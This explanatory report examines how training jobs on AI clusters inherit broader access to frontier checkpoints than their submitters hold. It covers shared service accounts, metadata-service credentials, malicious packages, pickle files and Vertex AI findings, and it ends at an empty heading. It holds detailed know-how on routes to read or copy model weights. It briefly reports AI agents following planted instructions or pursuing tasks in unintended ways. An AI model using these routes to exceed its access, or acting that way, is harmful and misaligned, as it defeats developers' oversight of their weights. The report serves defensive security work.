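# What researchers' code can reach when it runs under a training job's credentials

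## Whose permissions does a researcher's code use when it runs as a training job?

AI developers train and test their models on clusters, which are groups of machines with graphics processors (GPUs), connected by a fast network. Researchers usually run code on a cluster by submitting a job rather than logging in to a machine and starting a program by hand. A job is a program, usually packaged with its libraries in a container, that runs on the cluster for training, evaluation or analysis. A scheduler, such as Kubernetes or Slurm, picks the machine, or node, to run it. The submitter is the person or AI agent that launches the job.

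Most jobs need to read something valuable, either training data or a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces). Frontier checkpoints hold the weights of a developer's most capable models, and anyone with a copy can run the model outside the developer's control. A developer can allow only a few staff to read those files, but a job usually reads files under a job identity, a machine account whose permissions the job's code uses, rather than under its submitter's account. The storage system checks only the job identity. Inherited privilege is access that code has because of its job identity or the machine it runs on, whether or not the submitter has the same access.

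### Identities, permissions and tokens

Much of the vocabulary dates from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and its definitions are still useful. To authenticate is to verify who is making a request, and to authorize is to grant access. A principal is the entity that holds the grant, which they also call "the unit of accountability". An access control list names the principals that may reach an object. A protection group is a principal that several people use, so a job identity shared by a whole research department is a protection group.

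A job's identity is usually a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses roles for the same purpose. The platform issues the job a token, a string of characters that the code attaches to each request to prove its identity, so nobody has to type a password. A short-lived token expires after a set time, which limits how long a stolen copy is useful. Expiry does little to limit the job itself, which can normally fetch a new token when the old one expires.

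### From submission to results

To fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples), a researcher sends the platform her code and a configuration that specifies the container image, the number of GPUs, the input and output locations, and often the identity the job will run under. The platform authenticates her and checks that she may create jobs. The large cloud platforms also check that she may use the identity she named. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* calls this permission "actAs". AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon SageMaker AI Identity and Access* covers the counterpart, "PassRole", which a user needs to pass a role to SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. If she names no identity, some platforms use a default.

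These checks determine whether the researcher may use the account, without comparing what the account can read with what she can read. Google's Service Account User role, for example, lets a person attach a service account to a resource but not create the account's tokens directly. However, the code that person chooses to run on the resource can still obtain the account's credentials. Google Cloud therefore advises caution when granting the role on highly privileged accounts, because an account's security depends on who can manage and use it.

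Kubernetes' own permission rules include no equivalent check. Administrators divide a cluster into partitions called namespaces, and a pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers, can use any service account in its namespace. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* therefore warns that anyone who can create workloads in a namespace gets the access of every service account there. They can also reach the namespace's secrets (stored passwords and keys) and its persistent volumes, which hold files, because a pod can mount them. The guidance advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak.

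The scheduler next looks for a node with enough free GPUs. It does not check what the submitter is allowed to read. One node may run jobs from several people. Kubernetes recommends that operators add placement rules to keep pods with powerful accounts away from untrusted pods. Without such rules, both may run on the same node.

The platform attaches the job identity when the container starts. Google Cloud describes the attached account as the identity of any job running on that resource. The code then gets its credentials without a password. In Kubernetes, it reads a token from a file that the system mounts into each pod by default. On a cloud machine, it usually uses the metadata service, an address inside the machine where any program running there can usually request the machine's or the job's credentials. AWS says its version of the service saves customers from writing long-lived keys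 into their programs, and only software on the machine can reach that service. The credentials are temporary, and according to AWS's *Retrieve security credentials from instance metadata*, new ones are available at least five minutes before the old ones expire.

The metadata service does not by itself distinguish between programs on the machine. AWS warns that no authentication protects the data, and that those able to view it include "potentially any software running on the instance" (quoted in PacketMischief's *Amazon EC2 Credential Exfiltration*, 2023). A package the researcher downloaded can therefore obtain the same credentials as a script she wrote herself.

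When the code requests a checkpoint, the storage service authenticates the token, finds the job identity behind it and looks up what that identity may do. In SageMaker, according to AWS's documentation, the job reaches stored data through the execution role named in the job request. AWS's *How do I resolve Amazon S3 AccessDenied errors* explains that a training job needs rights to list, read and write stored objects, and that missing rights can stop it. A job may therefore fail to access files that its submitter can open under her own name, or succeed in accessing files that she can't.

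Many clusters also mount shared storage, which makes a remote file system appear as an ordinary folder inside the container. The code then opens files by path, without presenting a cloud token. The remaining protection is the file system's owner and group settings, which apply to the user ID the container runs under, and containers from different people may well run under the same ID. Slurm, a job scheduler from supercomputing, is a partial exception. It normally runs a job under the submitter's own account on the machine, so access to mounted storage depends on that person's permissions. Requests from the job to a cloud storage service can still use the node's role.

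The job also writes its results under the job identity. If that identity can read a frontier checkpoint and write to a folder open to the whole company, the code can copy the checkpoint into the folder, and the folder's looser access rules then apply to the copy. Saltzer and Schroeder call the missing property confinement, which means letting a program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them. Checking read permissions does not provide confinement. After the job ends and its container disappears, the job identity remains in place for the next submitter.

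### Least privilege

Security engineers judge arrangements like this one against the principle of least privilege, which holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) included it among eight design principles. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, had credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder argued chiefly that the principle limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it shortens the investigation when someone misuses a privilege, because fewer programs hold that privilege.

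The rule covers programs as well as users, and a shared job identity breaks it for programs even when every user is trustworthy. A shared account must hold every permission that any of its jobs needs. A job that cleans up old log files can therefore read a checkpoint it doesn't need if it shares an account with the job that resumes frontier training. After a leak, the investigation should cover every program that ran under the account.

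Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access and a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Cloud storage under a shared identity only partly satisfies this principle, because the storage service checks each read but identifies the source only as the shared account. An investigator who wants a person's name has to match the storage records against the scheduler's.

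Excess permissions are also hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that normal use does not reveal unwanted access paths, because normal users do not try them. When a job has too few permissions, it stops with an error and somebody soon fixes it, but excess permissions cause no error.

### How far the confused deputy fits

A second old idea often comes up here, though it fits training platforms less well. Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, let users name a file for debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the operators gave it a license to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as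 the place for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had its license, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources", the user's and its own, without any way to keep them apart. Alan Karp, in a message quoted on a W3C mailing list in 2022, reduced the classic case to a call with two arguments, one of which should use the user's permissions and the other the deputy's. In GNU's short definition, the cause is the separation of designation from authorization, which means that one party names the object and it is opened using another party's rights.

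A training platform fits this description when it launches a job. The submitter names a job identity, and the platform, which can start containers under many identities, starts the job under that one. If the platform does not check whether the submitter may use that identity, it has the same flaw as the compiler. Several Google services once had this flaw. Google Cloud reports that users of its managed Apache Airflow service, which runs scheduled workflows, could attach any service account in a project, even without permission to impersonate it. It says such configurations might have given users "elevated, non-obvious permissions". Google now requires the check, though the old behavior persists for some organizations.

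Launch tools that sit between the researcher and the platform can bring the problem back. In Weights & Biases' *Set up Vertex AI*, an administrator gives the tool's service account permission to create jobs, and a queue's settings can select the identity those jobs run under. The cloud platform then checks the tool's permissions rather than the researcher's, so whether a particular researcher can use that identity depends on who may add jobs to the queue.

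Once the job is running, it differs from Hardy's case in most respects. Hardy's compiler was a trusted program that a user misdirected. In a job, the submitter wrote or chose the program, and the code requests the checkpoint with authority that the platform deliberately gave it. The job normally runs with only the job identity's permissions, because the submitter's own permissions are left behind at submission. Such a job therefore couldn't use Tymshare's first repair, a system call that let a program "switch hats" and act on the user's authority alone. Hardy's user could misdirect one output file, whereas a submitter can have the code do anything the job identity allows.

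There are exceptions inside running jobs. A platform team might write a fixed evaluation program that takes a checkpoint's location from any colleague and opens the checkpoint with the permissions of a powerful account, not the colleague's own. This is close to Hardy's case. Hardy also mentioned a related problem, the Trojan horse, in which a program abuses the authority of the person who ran it. A malicious package inside a training job is a Trojan horse that abuses the job identity's authority instead.

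Hardy's preferred fix was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorizes its use. The user would have had to give the compiler a token for the output file, and could not have produced one for the billing file. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control systems and capabilities differ fundamentally, not just in notation. Credentials that cover only one job's declared inputs and outputs partly follow the capability approach.

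### What one person can reach

A person's own grants, then, understate what that person can read. Let G(p) be the grants that person p holds directly, J(p) the set of job identities under which p may launch code, and A(j) the permissions of job identity j. The person's effective access is

E(p) = G(p) ∪ A(j₁) ∪ A(j₂) ∪ … for every job identity j in J(p).

In words, effective access is the person's own grants plus the permissions of every job identity they may launch code under.

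An administrator can start building J(p) from "actAs" grants on Google Cloud or "PassRole" grants on AWS. In Kubernetes, J(p) contains every service account in each namespace where the person may create workloads, and A(j) has to include the secrets and volumes that a job there can mount. Accounts can also give access to other accounts. Google Cloud describes a chain in which account A obtains a token for account C through account B, so a person who may launch code under A effectively has C's permissions too. The result shows what someone could read, but not whether they have read it. Whether they could copy it out of the cluster also depends on egress, the network traffic that the developer allows to leave the research environment.

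In a hypothetical example, a developer has 600 staff who can launch jobs, and 15 of them are on the access list for the frontier checkpoints. All jobs share one job identity, which can read the checkpoints because a training run that stops halfway has to load its last checkpoint to resume.

If one of the 585 people who are not on the list tries to open a checkpoint under her own account, the storage service refuses. She can still read it by submitting a job whose code opens the same file. The platform confirms that she may launch jobs and use the shared identity, and the storage service returns the file because that identity has permission. In the formula, the checkpoint is missing from G(p) but present in A(j). The same is true for the other 584 people, so 600 people can read the files, although the list shows only 15.

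Every check in this example worked as its designers intended. A reviewer who prints the access list finds 15 names and one machine account. To learn that the entire research staff can use that account, the reviewer has to check the settings that govern who may launch jobs under it. If the developer moved the checkpoint permission to a separate job identity that only 40 of the staff could use, the number of people who could read the checkpoints would fall to between 40 and 55, depending on how many of the original 15 were among the 40.

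## Who or what writes the code that runs inside these jobs?

In the hypothetical example above, 600 people can read the frontier checkpoints because all of them can launch jobs. That count leaves out other people whose code runs in those jobs, and the submitter often writes only a small part of the code. A training script of a few hundred lines may load dozens of packages, which load others, and it may start from a model file that somebody else made. Any code in the packages or the model file normally runs with the same permissions as the script.

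Anyone who can change one of those files can therefore use the job's permissions without submitting a job. That person might be a colleague, a stranger who publishes packages, or someone who tampered with a model file. An AI agent may also have written the script itself. Developers can vet their staff, review code before it runs, or narrow each job's credentials. How much each measure helps depends heavily on where the code came from.

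### Insiders

In October 2024 ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, confirmed that it had fired an intern for sabotaging training jobs. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Intern Fired by TikTok Owner for Sabotaging Its AI Model*, the company said he had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of one team's research project. It said he had not affected its commercial projects or its large models. Rogelberg (2024), in *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, reported the firing under a headline that put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance called loss figures of that size seriously exaggerated.

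ByteDance then sued the intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology (Wang and Jin, *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*). According to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), the court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and to forfeit his internship wages, but rejected the larger damages claim and the demand for an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

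How much Tian did is disputed. He said on a podcast that he had GPT write a program to stop or freeze another intern's jobs, and that he used it about five times in roughly ten days. He said the other intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources, and he denied touching anyone else's experiments. Several former colleagues, writing under their own names, allege a much longer campaign against two projects, from March to July 2024. ByteDance's internal notice covered only June and July. Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), an opinion column, relays the colleagues' claim that he altered training code, model weights and an installed copy of PyTorch, the software framework the training used.

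According to the column, the intern could have had such access because he ran a project that used more than a thousand GPUs, and people in that position need to log in to training machines and change the software on them. The colleagues said the group's shared storage let members read and write each other's directories, which saved them from storing terabytes of data twice.

If the colleagues are right, Tian's code ran inside jobs that other people launched. A count of who may launch jobs misses this route. To cover it, J(p) in the earlier formula would have to include every job identity whose jobs load files that person p can change. In the example, a separate job identity for the checkpoints cut the number of potential readers to 55 at most. If jobs under that identity load a library from a folder that all 600 staff can edit, the number returns to 600.

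The ByteDance case concerned sabotage of training, not theft of weights. It is evidence that an insider can disrupt colleagues' jobs, but it doesn't establish that this insider could have read or copied a frontier checkpoint.

A second Chinese case, also from 2024, involved deletion. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports that a Beijing company moved one department's data to a new cluster and told its staff they would lose access to the old one. About a month later, an engineer from that department logged in to the old cluster with his existing password and used administrator rights to start deleting another department's files. The system's maintainers noticed and stopped him after seventeen hours, when 89 terabytes had been deleted. He said he had thought the files were no longer needed, but prosecutors concluded that he was making room for an acquaintance's model.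 A court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison, and he lost his appeal. His login was a standing privilege, meaning access that remains available even when no one is using it.

Vetting before hiring would probably have found little in either case. Tian had been at ByteDance for about three years, and both accounts of his motive involve disputes that arose at work. Code review wouldn't have helped much either, because reviewers usually look at changes to a project's own code, not at the libraries installed on a particular machine.

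Narrower permissions look more useful. Read-only access to colleagues' directories would have blocked the shared-storage route that Tian's colleagues describe, though it would not have prevented a direct login to a colleague's machine. Closing the Beijing engineer's old account would have prevented the deletion. But permissions can't stop a project's leader from damaging that project, because leading it requires the access.

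### Third-party packages

Researchers install most of their software from public registries such as PyPI, the main one for Python. LiteLLM, a package on PyPI, lets a program send requests to many language models through one interface. Paganini (2026), in *Malicious LiteLLM versions linked to TeamPCP supply chain attack*, reports that the package gets more than 95 million downloads a month.

On 24 March 2026, two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI. PyPI quarantined them about 40 minutes later, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The maintainers believe the compromise began with Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their build process. Paganini reports that the malicious code looked for SSH keys (which open remote machines), cloud data, cryptocurrency wallets and the ".env" files where programmers often keep passwords. It also carried tools for spreading through Kubernetes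 clusters, as well as a backdoor that could fetch more programs.

Researchers might naturally use LiteLLM in an evaluation job that compares several models. Malicious code in the package could then have taken the job's Kubernetes token and cloud credentials, along with any keys the researcher had supplied for other services, such as an experiment tracker. It could also have opened any files the job had mounted, and read a frontier checkpoint if the job's identity had access to one.

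Reading a checkpoint is easier than sending it to an outsider, because frontier weights are very large files and the transfer takes time and an open network route. An access token fits in a single request, and until it expires, a thief can use it from outside the research network if the storage service accepts requests from there.

Clusters start jobs constantly, so many jobs could have installed the malicious release in the forty minutes before PyPI removed it. If a cluster started 90 jobs an hour and each one installed the newest version of its packages, 60 jobs would have installed the release in that time.

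Vetting a developer's own staff doesn't stop an outsider who has taken over a package. Reviewing the researcher's script wouldn't help much either, since the reviewer would see only a familiar library name on an import line. Few teams could read every package they use, let alone every new version.

An easier form of review is to approve particular versions and install only those. LiteLLM reports that customers running its official Docker image were not affected by the attack because the image pins its dependencies, meaning it names fixed versions instead of taking the latest. The maintainers later published checksums for the releases they had audited. A checksum is computed from a file's contents, so a user can confirm that a download matches the audited copy. A team that waits a day before accepting any new release would also have avoided these two versions. However, waiting works only if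 somebody else discovers the problem in the meantime, and a less noticeable compromise could go undetected for longer than a day.

Narrow credentials help when pinning fails to keep out a malicious package. The package still runs, but it can reach only what the job can reach. For example, an evaluation job that queries models over a network doesn't need read access to checkpoint storage.

### Model files that run code when loaded

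Some model file formats can contain instructions as well as data, though many researchers treat the files as data alone. The best-known example is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file and rebuilding it later. A pickle file describes how to rebuild the object, which can include calling a function. Hadad (2026) explains in *Pickle in the Middle* that whoever controls such a file can make it run any Python code as soon as a program loads it, before the program has checked its contents. Machine-learning tools commonly save models this way, either directly or through a wrapper called Joblib.

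Loading an unfamiliar pickle file is equivalent to running an unfamiliar program under the job's identity. Researchers may load a stranger's weights without hesitating, even if they would never run a stranger's script on the cluster.

Safer formats contain no instructions to execute. The safetensors format, for instance, holds only arrays of numbers and a short header that lists each array's name, type, shape and position, so the loader copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. PyTorch can also load pickle files in a restricted mode that rebuilds only approved types of object, but this protection is weaker because it depends on the restriction having no flaws.

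Neither approach covers everything that arrives with a model. Some models include Python code that defines an unusual architecture, and that code runs like any other. A safe format also doesn't guarantee that the weights are the ones the original developer published.

Hadad, a researcher at the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found a way for an outsider to replace a model file during an upload, and built a working proof of concept. The flaw was in Google's Python library for Vertex AI, its machine-learning platform. When a user uploaded a model without choosing a storage location, the library generated a predictable name for one and checked that the location existed, but not who owned it. An outsider who had already claimed the name would receive the model and could swap in a malicious file before Vertex AI read it. The attack worked only if the victim had not yet set up the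 default location in that region and the outsider made the swap within about 2.5 seconds.

The malicious code ran when the victim deployed the model, in a serving container (one that answers queries to a model) rather than a training job. It obtained the container's credentials from the metadata service. The credentials were for an account in a Google-managed project, and the account's token had the broadest scope Google Cloud offers. In Hadad's test environment, the account could read model files from other deployments in the same project, including a complete model with its trained weights. It could also list the names of the victim's datasets and tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

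Hadad reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google released a first fix on 31 March, which added a random element to the location's name, and a second on 15 April, which checks who owns the location. Both fixes protect the upload but don't change how pickle works, and because they are made to a library on the customer's side, they can't limit what the serving account may read.

The victim in this attack uses ordinary code and makes no obvious mistake, so neither vetting nor a normal code review would prevent it. A careful reviewer might have insisted that the code name the storage location explicitly, as Hadad recommends. Comparing the file's checksum before loading it would have exposed the swap, and a file format that can't contain executable code would have stopped the attacker's code from running. Giving the serving account narrower permissions would have done the most to protect other people's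 weights, because the malicious file could then have reached only its own deployment.

### AI agents that write and launch experiments

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, writes and runs code, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Given a research question, an agent can write a training script and submit the job. If the job fails, the agent can read the logs, correct the script and resubmit. It may use its own account or a researcher's.

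Model-written code can reach a cluster without an agent. Tian says he used a program that GPT wrote. Models can also help with defence. Hadad used one to look for flaws in Google's library, and writes that analysis that once took days now goes significantly faster.

A researcher who writes and submits her own script knows roughly what it does, even if she knows little about the packages it loads. When an agent writes the script, she may see only a summary of the experiment, the number of GPUs and the expected cost. Her approval then means that she thinks the experiment is worth running, not that she knows what the code does. The scheduler accepts the job either way, and its records may name her as the submitter.

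Agents can submit more code than a researcher has time to read carefully. Suppose one researcher supervises agents that submit 30 jobs a day, each with 400 lines of new code. At 500 lines an hour, she would need 24 hours to review one day's 12,000 lines. She can either limit the agents to the speed at which she reads or approve code she hasn't read.

Some of the code doesn't exist yet when someone approves the job. An agent inside a running job can write and run a new program hours later. Similarly, a job that trains a model to write software often runs the model's programs to see whether they pass tests. A person can approve the system that generates and runs these programs, but not each program in advance.

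An agent can also do harm by getting a file path wrong, installing a compromised package, or following instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page it reads. Or it may pursue its task in a way that nobody intended, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Background checks on the supervising researcher reveal very little about how a model will behave when it writes code. Testing the model before giving it access is the nearest equivalent, but a model that behaves well in tests may still encounter a malicious package later. A second model can review code much faster than a person can and may well catch obvious problems. It can also miss what the first model missed, particularly if the two are closely related.

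Limits on credentials work even if nobody reads the code. An agent that works through a researcher's account can use every job identity the researcher can. A separate account with fewer job identities would reduce what the agent can reach, and a sandbox, which limits what code can do to its host machine and network, would restrict it further. These limits help least with jobs that need the valuable files. A job that fine-tunes a frontier checkpoint has to read that checkpoint, whoever or whatever wrote its code.

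## How do jobs end up with more access than the people who launch them?

Many jobs have access they do not need. Somebody usually granted it for another purpose, often before the job existed.

### Where the extra access comes from

A cloud provider has to choose the permissions of its default job identity before it knows where a customer keeps files. If that identity could read only one folder, most customers' first jobs would fail, so the provider has a reason to let it read all of the customer's storage.

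According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, the default identity on Google Cloud also belongs to a whole project, the unit in which the platform groups a customer's resources. A project's authorized users also share its models, so any of them can access, change or delete a model that another user registered.

Shared accounts gain permissions over time. When a team's jobs need a new dataset, the quickest solution is to add the permission to the shared account, which also gives it to every other team's jobs. If ten teams share an account and each needs three different storage buckets (the top-level folders of cloud storage), every job can read 30 buckets but needs only three. Removing a permission later is risky because nobody knows which jobs still depend on it.

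Nodes are another source. A node has an account of its own, which it uses to download container images, send logs and sometimes attach storage. Because a job can often get the node's credentials from the metadata service, it may have two sets of permissions. For a job that runs under identity j on node n, they are

A(j) ∪ N(n),

where N(n) is what the node's account may do. If the operator blocks containers from requesting the node's credentials, N(n) drops out.

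A job's access can depend partly on where the scheduler places it. Suppose a cluster has 500 nodes, and 40 of them can read frontier checkpoints because operators set them up for a training run and later returned them to the general pool. A job placed on one node at random has an 8 percent chance of getting that access, and a job spread over eight nodes would get it on at least one of them about half the time. The submitter didn't ask for this access and may never notice it, and a review that covers only job identities would miss it.

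Shared file systems can give a job extra access even without a cloud account. In the traditional mode of NFS, a common protocol for network storage, the server checks which machine is connecting and then accepts whatever user ID that machine reports. This is reasonable if administrators control every connected machine and users can't choose their own IDs. Containers weaken the second assumption, because the image or the job's settings often determine the ID. Code that runs under a colleague's ID can open that colleague's files. NFS also has a mode that authenticates users cryptographically, but it is harder to use for jobs that keep running for days after the submitter logs out.

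### ModeLeak

The main documented case is *ModeLeak*, which Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 published in November 2024. It describes two findings about Vertex AI.

The first concerns custom jobs, in which a customer supplies the training code. Vertex AI runs them in a tenant project, which Google manages and keeps separate from the customer's own project. The researchers launched a job with their own container image and found that their code ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. A service agent is an account that Google creates and manages so that one of its services can act for a customer.

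This account could list every service account in the customer's project. It could also create, delete, read and write all the project's storage buckets and read all its BigQuery tables. The researchers needed only the permission to create custom jobs to use this account, so a colleague with that permission and no access to any data could have read everything the project stored in those services and deleted the buckets.

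The job also let the researchers read a start-up script on the machine, which contained details of Google's internal repositories of container images. They used these details to download images that their original account could not reach. Unit 42 could not determine how far this access extended.

The second finding starts with a deployed model rather than a training job. The researchers altered a model so that deploying it ran their code, as might happen if a data scientist deployed a malicious model from a public repository. The code ran under the custom-online-prediction account, in the tenant project that served the customer's models.

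That account could not create, change or delete anything, but it could see the project's three Kubernetes clusters and the other deployments on them, including those made by other teams. The researchers used its read permissions to copy the container images and files of every deployed model. The files included adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's console had disabled the export button for these fine-tuned models, but the storage permissions still allowed copying.

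Read-only access prevents damage to files, but it does little to protect model weights from theft, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Unit 42's test shows the loss of customers' fine-tuning and smaller models, but not of frontier weights, since Unit 42 does not report copying the large base models underneath the adapters. A developer would be more exposed if such an account could read its complete frontier checkpoints.

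Unit 42 ran both tests in its own environment and doesn't report any attack on a real customer. Palo Alto Networks advertises its products for this kind of problem in the same article, but Google evidently took the findings seriously enough to act on them.

### What Google fixed

Unit 42 says Google made changes that eliminated both specific issues but does not describe them, and SC Media's coverage at the time adds no technical detail. Later evidence suggests the fixes were fairly narrow.

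For training jobs, the role that Google Cloud now lists for the Custom Code Service Agent still includes permission to create and delete storage buckets, to read, write and delete the objects in them, and to read and change BigQuery data. Google Cloud also warns that the permission to create custom jobs is "highly privileged" and "effectively grants editor-level access" to services such as storage and BigQuery. So most of what Unit 42 reported as privilege escalation is the documented default today. Google may have closed the route into its internal repositories, or fixed something else that Unit 42 did not spell out.

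The evidence for deployed models comes from an attack that Hadad reported to Google in March 2026. In his test, too, the serving container's account could read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project. Either the earlier fix had closed only one route to those files, or a later change had reopened the access.

### The Agent Engine finding

In March 2026, Unit 42 described a similar default in another part of Vertex AI, the Agent Engine service, which runs customers' AI agents (The Hacker News, 2026). In the test for *Double Agents*, Unit 42's researchers deployed an agent that fetched its own credentials from the metadata service and returned them to the caller. The credentials belonged to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, the default identity for deployed agents.

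With the account's credentials, the researchers could read the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project. An agent built to answer questions about one folder of documents could therefore have read a bucket of checkpoints in the same project. Unlike the training account in ModeLeak, this account had only read access to storage. The security company XM Cyber says the account could also read agents' chat sessions and memories.

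The same credentials let the researchers download restricted container images from Google's repositories and see the names of others they hadn't known about. But the researchers could not open a restricted Google bucket they found a reference to, and Google confirmed that separate controls prevent the account from altering its production images.

The test also showed that a token can appear to give more access than it does. Each token has scopes, which limit the Google services it can be used with. The scopes here included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and customers could not edit them. But a request needs both a suitable scope and permission on the data, and the default account had no permissions for those services. The token could give access to data in them only if an administrator later granted the account permission.

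Google responded mainly by revising its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how, and by recommending that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent needs. It also changed the deployment process in its agent toolkit, so the researchers' demonstration may no longer work as written. Unit 42 does not report that Google reduced the default account's access to storage.

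### Google's defaults and the alternatives to them

On Vertex AI, which Google's documentation now calls Agent Platform, a custom training job still runs as the Custom Code Service Agent if the submitter names no account. The container that serves a model has a default account with much narrower access. Google Cloud says this account can read the model's files and tells customers not to rely on it for anything else. Customers can't change its permissions, but they can replace it with an account of their own.

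Training jobs can also use a custom account. Google Cloud suggests this when many users launch jobs in one project but each user's jobs should reach only a particular bucket or table. A project can have at most 20 custom accounts per region for each service, so the developer with 600 researchers would need 30 projects to give each of them a separate account in one region. Batch inference, which runs a model over a large set of stored inputs, still uses Google's service agent for storage even if the customer has set up a custom account.

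Even after an administrator creates narrow accounts, submitters can still run jobs under the broad default account by leaving the account field blank. This requires only permission to create jobs, whereas running a job under a custom account requires permission to act as that account. For the narrow accounts to limit access, the administrator must also reduce the default account's role or reject jobs submitted without a specified account.

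The default role also includes permission to obtain access tokens for service accounts, which could undo the separation. Google Cloud lists this permission for the role, and Unit 42's 2024 list also included it. Because the role applies to the whole project, code in a default training job could request a token for a more powerful account there, unless another policy blocks it. In the earlier example, the developer moved the checkpoint permission to an account that only 40 people could use. If that account is in the same project as everyone's default jobs, 600 people may again be able to read the checkpoints.

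Putting the checkpoints in a separate project avoids this particular problem, provided the account that can read them is also in that project. Google's service agents can't access buckets in another project until somebody grants them access.

Agents have a newer alternative. According to Google Cloud's *Set up the environment*, deployed agents use the shared Reasoning Engine Service Agent by default, but Google Cloud recommends giving each agent its own identity, a preview feature that the developer has to request when creating the agent. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* says this identity starts with access to basics such as the agent's own logs, sessions and memories. Its tokens work only inside the environment where the agent runs, so stolen copies can't be used elsewhere, although malicious code inside that environment can still use them. Google Cloud lists four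 services that support these identities, including its managed Kubernetes service but not custom training jobs.

### Training jobs on Amazon and Microsoft

Amazon SageMaker has no fallback account for training jobs, so every request must name an execution role. Customers can still choose a broad one. Many teams create one role during setup and use it for every job, so all their jobs share one identity, much like Google's project-wide one. Amazon's ready-made full-access policy for SageMaker grants narrower storage access than Google's default role. It mostly covers objects in buckets whose names contain "sagemaker", though customers often add more access.

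Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning can let a job read data under the submitter's identity. The job then has the same access to that data as the person who launched it, and the storage records are easier to interpret because they contain a person's name. A job can also use an identity attached to the compute cluster, in which case everyone who can run jobs on the cluster shares that identity's permissions.

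A third route on Azure is a storage account key saved in a workspace, where a team keeps its jobs and data connections. The workspace can use the key to open files for any job, without a job identity. Workspaces have commonly connected to their default storage this way. The key opens the entire storage account no matter who launched the job, so a review of only identities and roles would miss it.

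If a training job on SageMaker can read a checkpoint, the customer gave its role that access. On Google Cloud, the job may be able to read the checkpoint even though nobody at the customer made a decision about it. On Azure, access depends more on how an administrator set up the workspace.

### Why providers keep broad defaults

Much of the extra access comes from providers making their platforms convenient for new customers. A platform loses users if its first example fails with a permissions error, and the provider has to answer support requests about missing permissions, while few customers complain about excess permissions.

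A default is hard to change once customers depend on it. If Google removed storage access from the Custom Code Service Agent, jobs that rely on that access would stop working. Google faced the same difficulty with its Airflow service, where the old behavior persists for some organizations. No existing jobs depended on agent identities when Google introduced them, which may be why they could start with so little access.

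Providers also know more about some workloads than others. A serving container needs one model, and the provider knows which one, so narrow default access is practical. A training job's code, however, may open files that aren't listed in its configuration. Providers could require submitters to declare every input, but that would break a good deal of existing research code.

As a compromise, Google Cloud suggests granting common permissions, such as logging and model access, to all agents in a project and granting data access to each agent separately. The same division would suit training jobs, since almost all of them write logs but few need a frontier checkpoint.

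### Whether an intended default is a vulnerability

Unit 42 calls broad default permissions for agents "a dangerous security flaw by design". A provider can reply that the permissions are documented, that customers can replace them, and that an administrator who lets someone create jobs has accepted the consequences. This reply is stronger now that Google states those consequences plainly. Expecting administrators to understand them is still a lot to ask, because "create custom jobs" sounds like permission to use some GPUs, and the warning about editor-level access is in a very long list of roles.

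Saltzer and Schroeder would probably have agreed with Unit 42, because their eight design principles include fail-safe defaults, under which a program has no access until somebody grants it. A default that lets a job read every bucket reverses this rule, whether or not the provider intended it.

A more useful test may be whether the customer could have seen the access and removed it. By that test, the second ModeLeak finding is a vulnerability, because a deployed model could copy other teams' models through an account in a Google-managed project, and customers could not edit that account's permissions. The training default is better described as an unsafe setting, because customers can now read about it and replace it.

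A provider that accepts something as a vulnerability can fix it for all customers at once, but if the provider documents it as a default, each customer has to find and understand the documentation, then change its own settings. A security team that works from lists of known vulnerabilities may never learn that it needs to do this.

AI developers that run their own clusters don't use Google's service agents, but their platform teams make the same choice when they decide what a job can read by default.

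## What can a job reach over the cluster network?

A job can gain access from its position on the network as well as from permissions given to an account, a node or a file. Clusters run shared services alongside the jobs, such as log collectors, file servers, container image registries and tools that install software. Some of these services answer any request from inside the cluster, because their operators assume that only trusted programs could have sent it. Jobs run inside the cluster, so anyone who can launch one can use those services.

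A large training run spans many nodes that constantly exchange results, and it also loads data and saves checkpoints over the network, so operators can't disconnect it. In Kubernetes, every pod can connect to every other pod unless an administrator adds rules to prevent it.

The earlier formula for a job under identity j on node n now needs another term:

A(j) ∪ N(n) ∪ V(j),

where V(j) is everything that the services within the job's reach will do for a caller without credentials. If one of those services hands out a key, V(j) also includes whatever that key opens. This term can be much larger than the other two, because a service that manages a cluster usually has more power than any job on it.

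### A customer's training job on SAP AI Core

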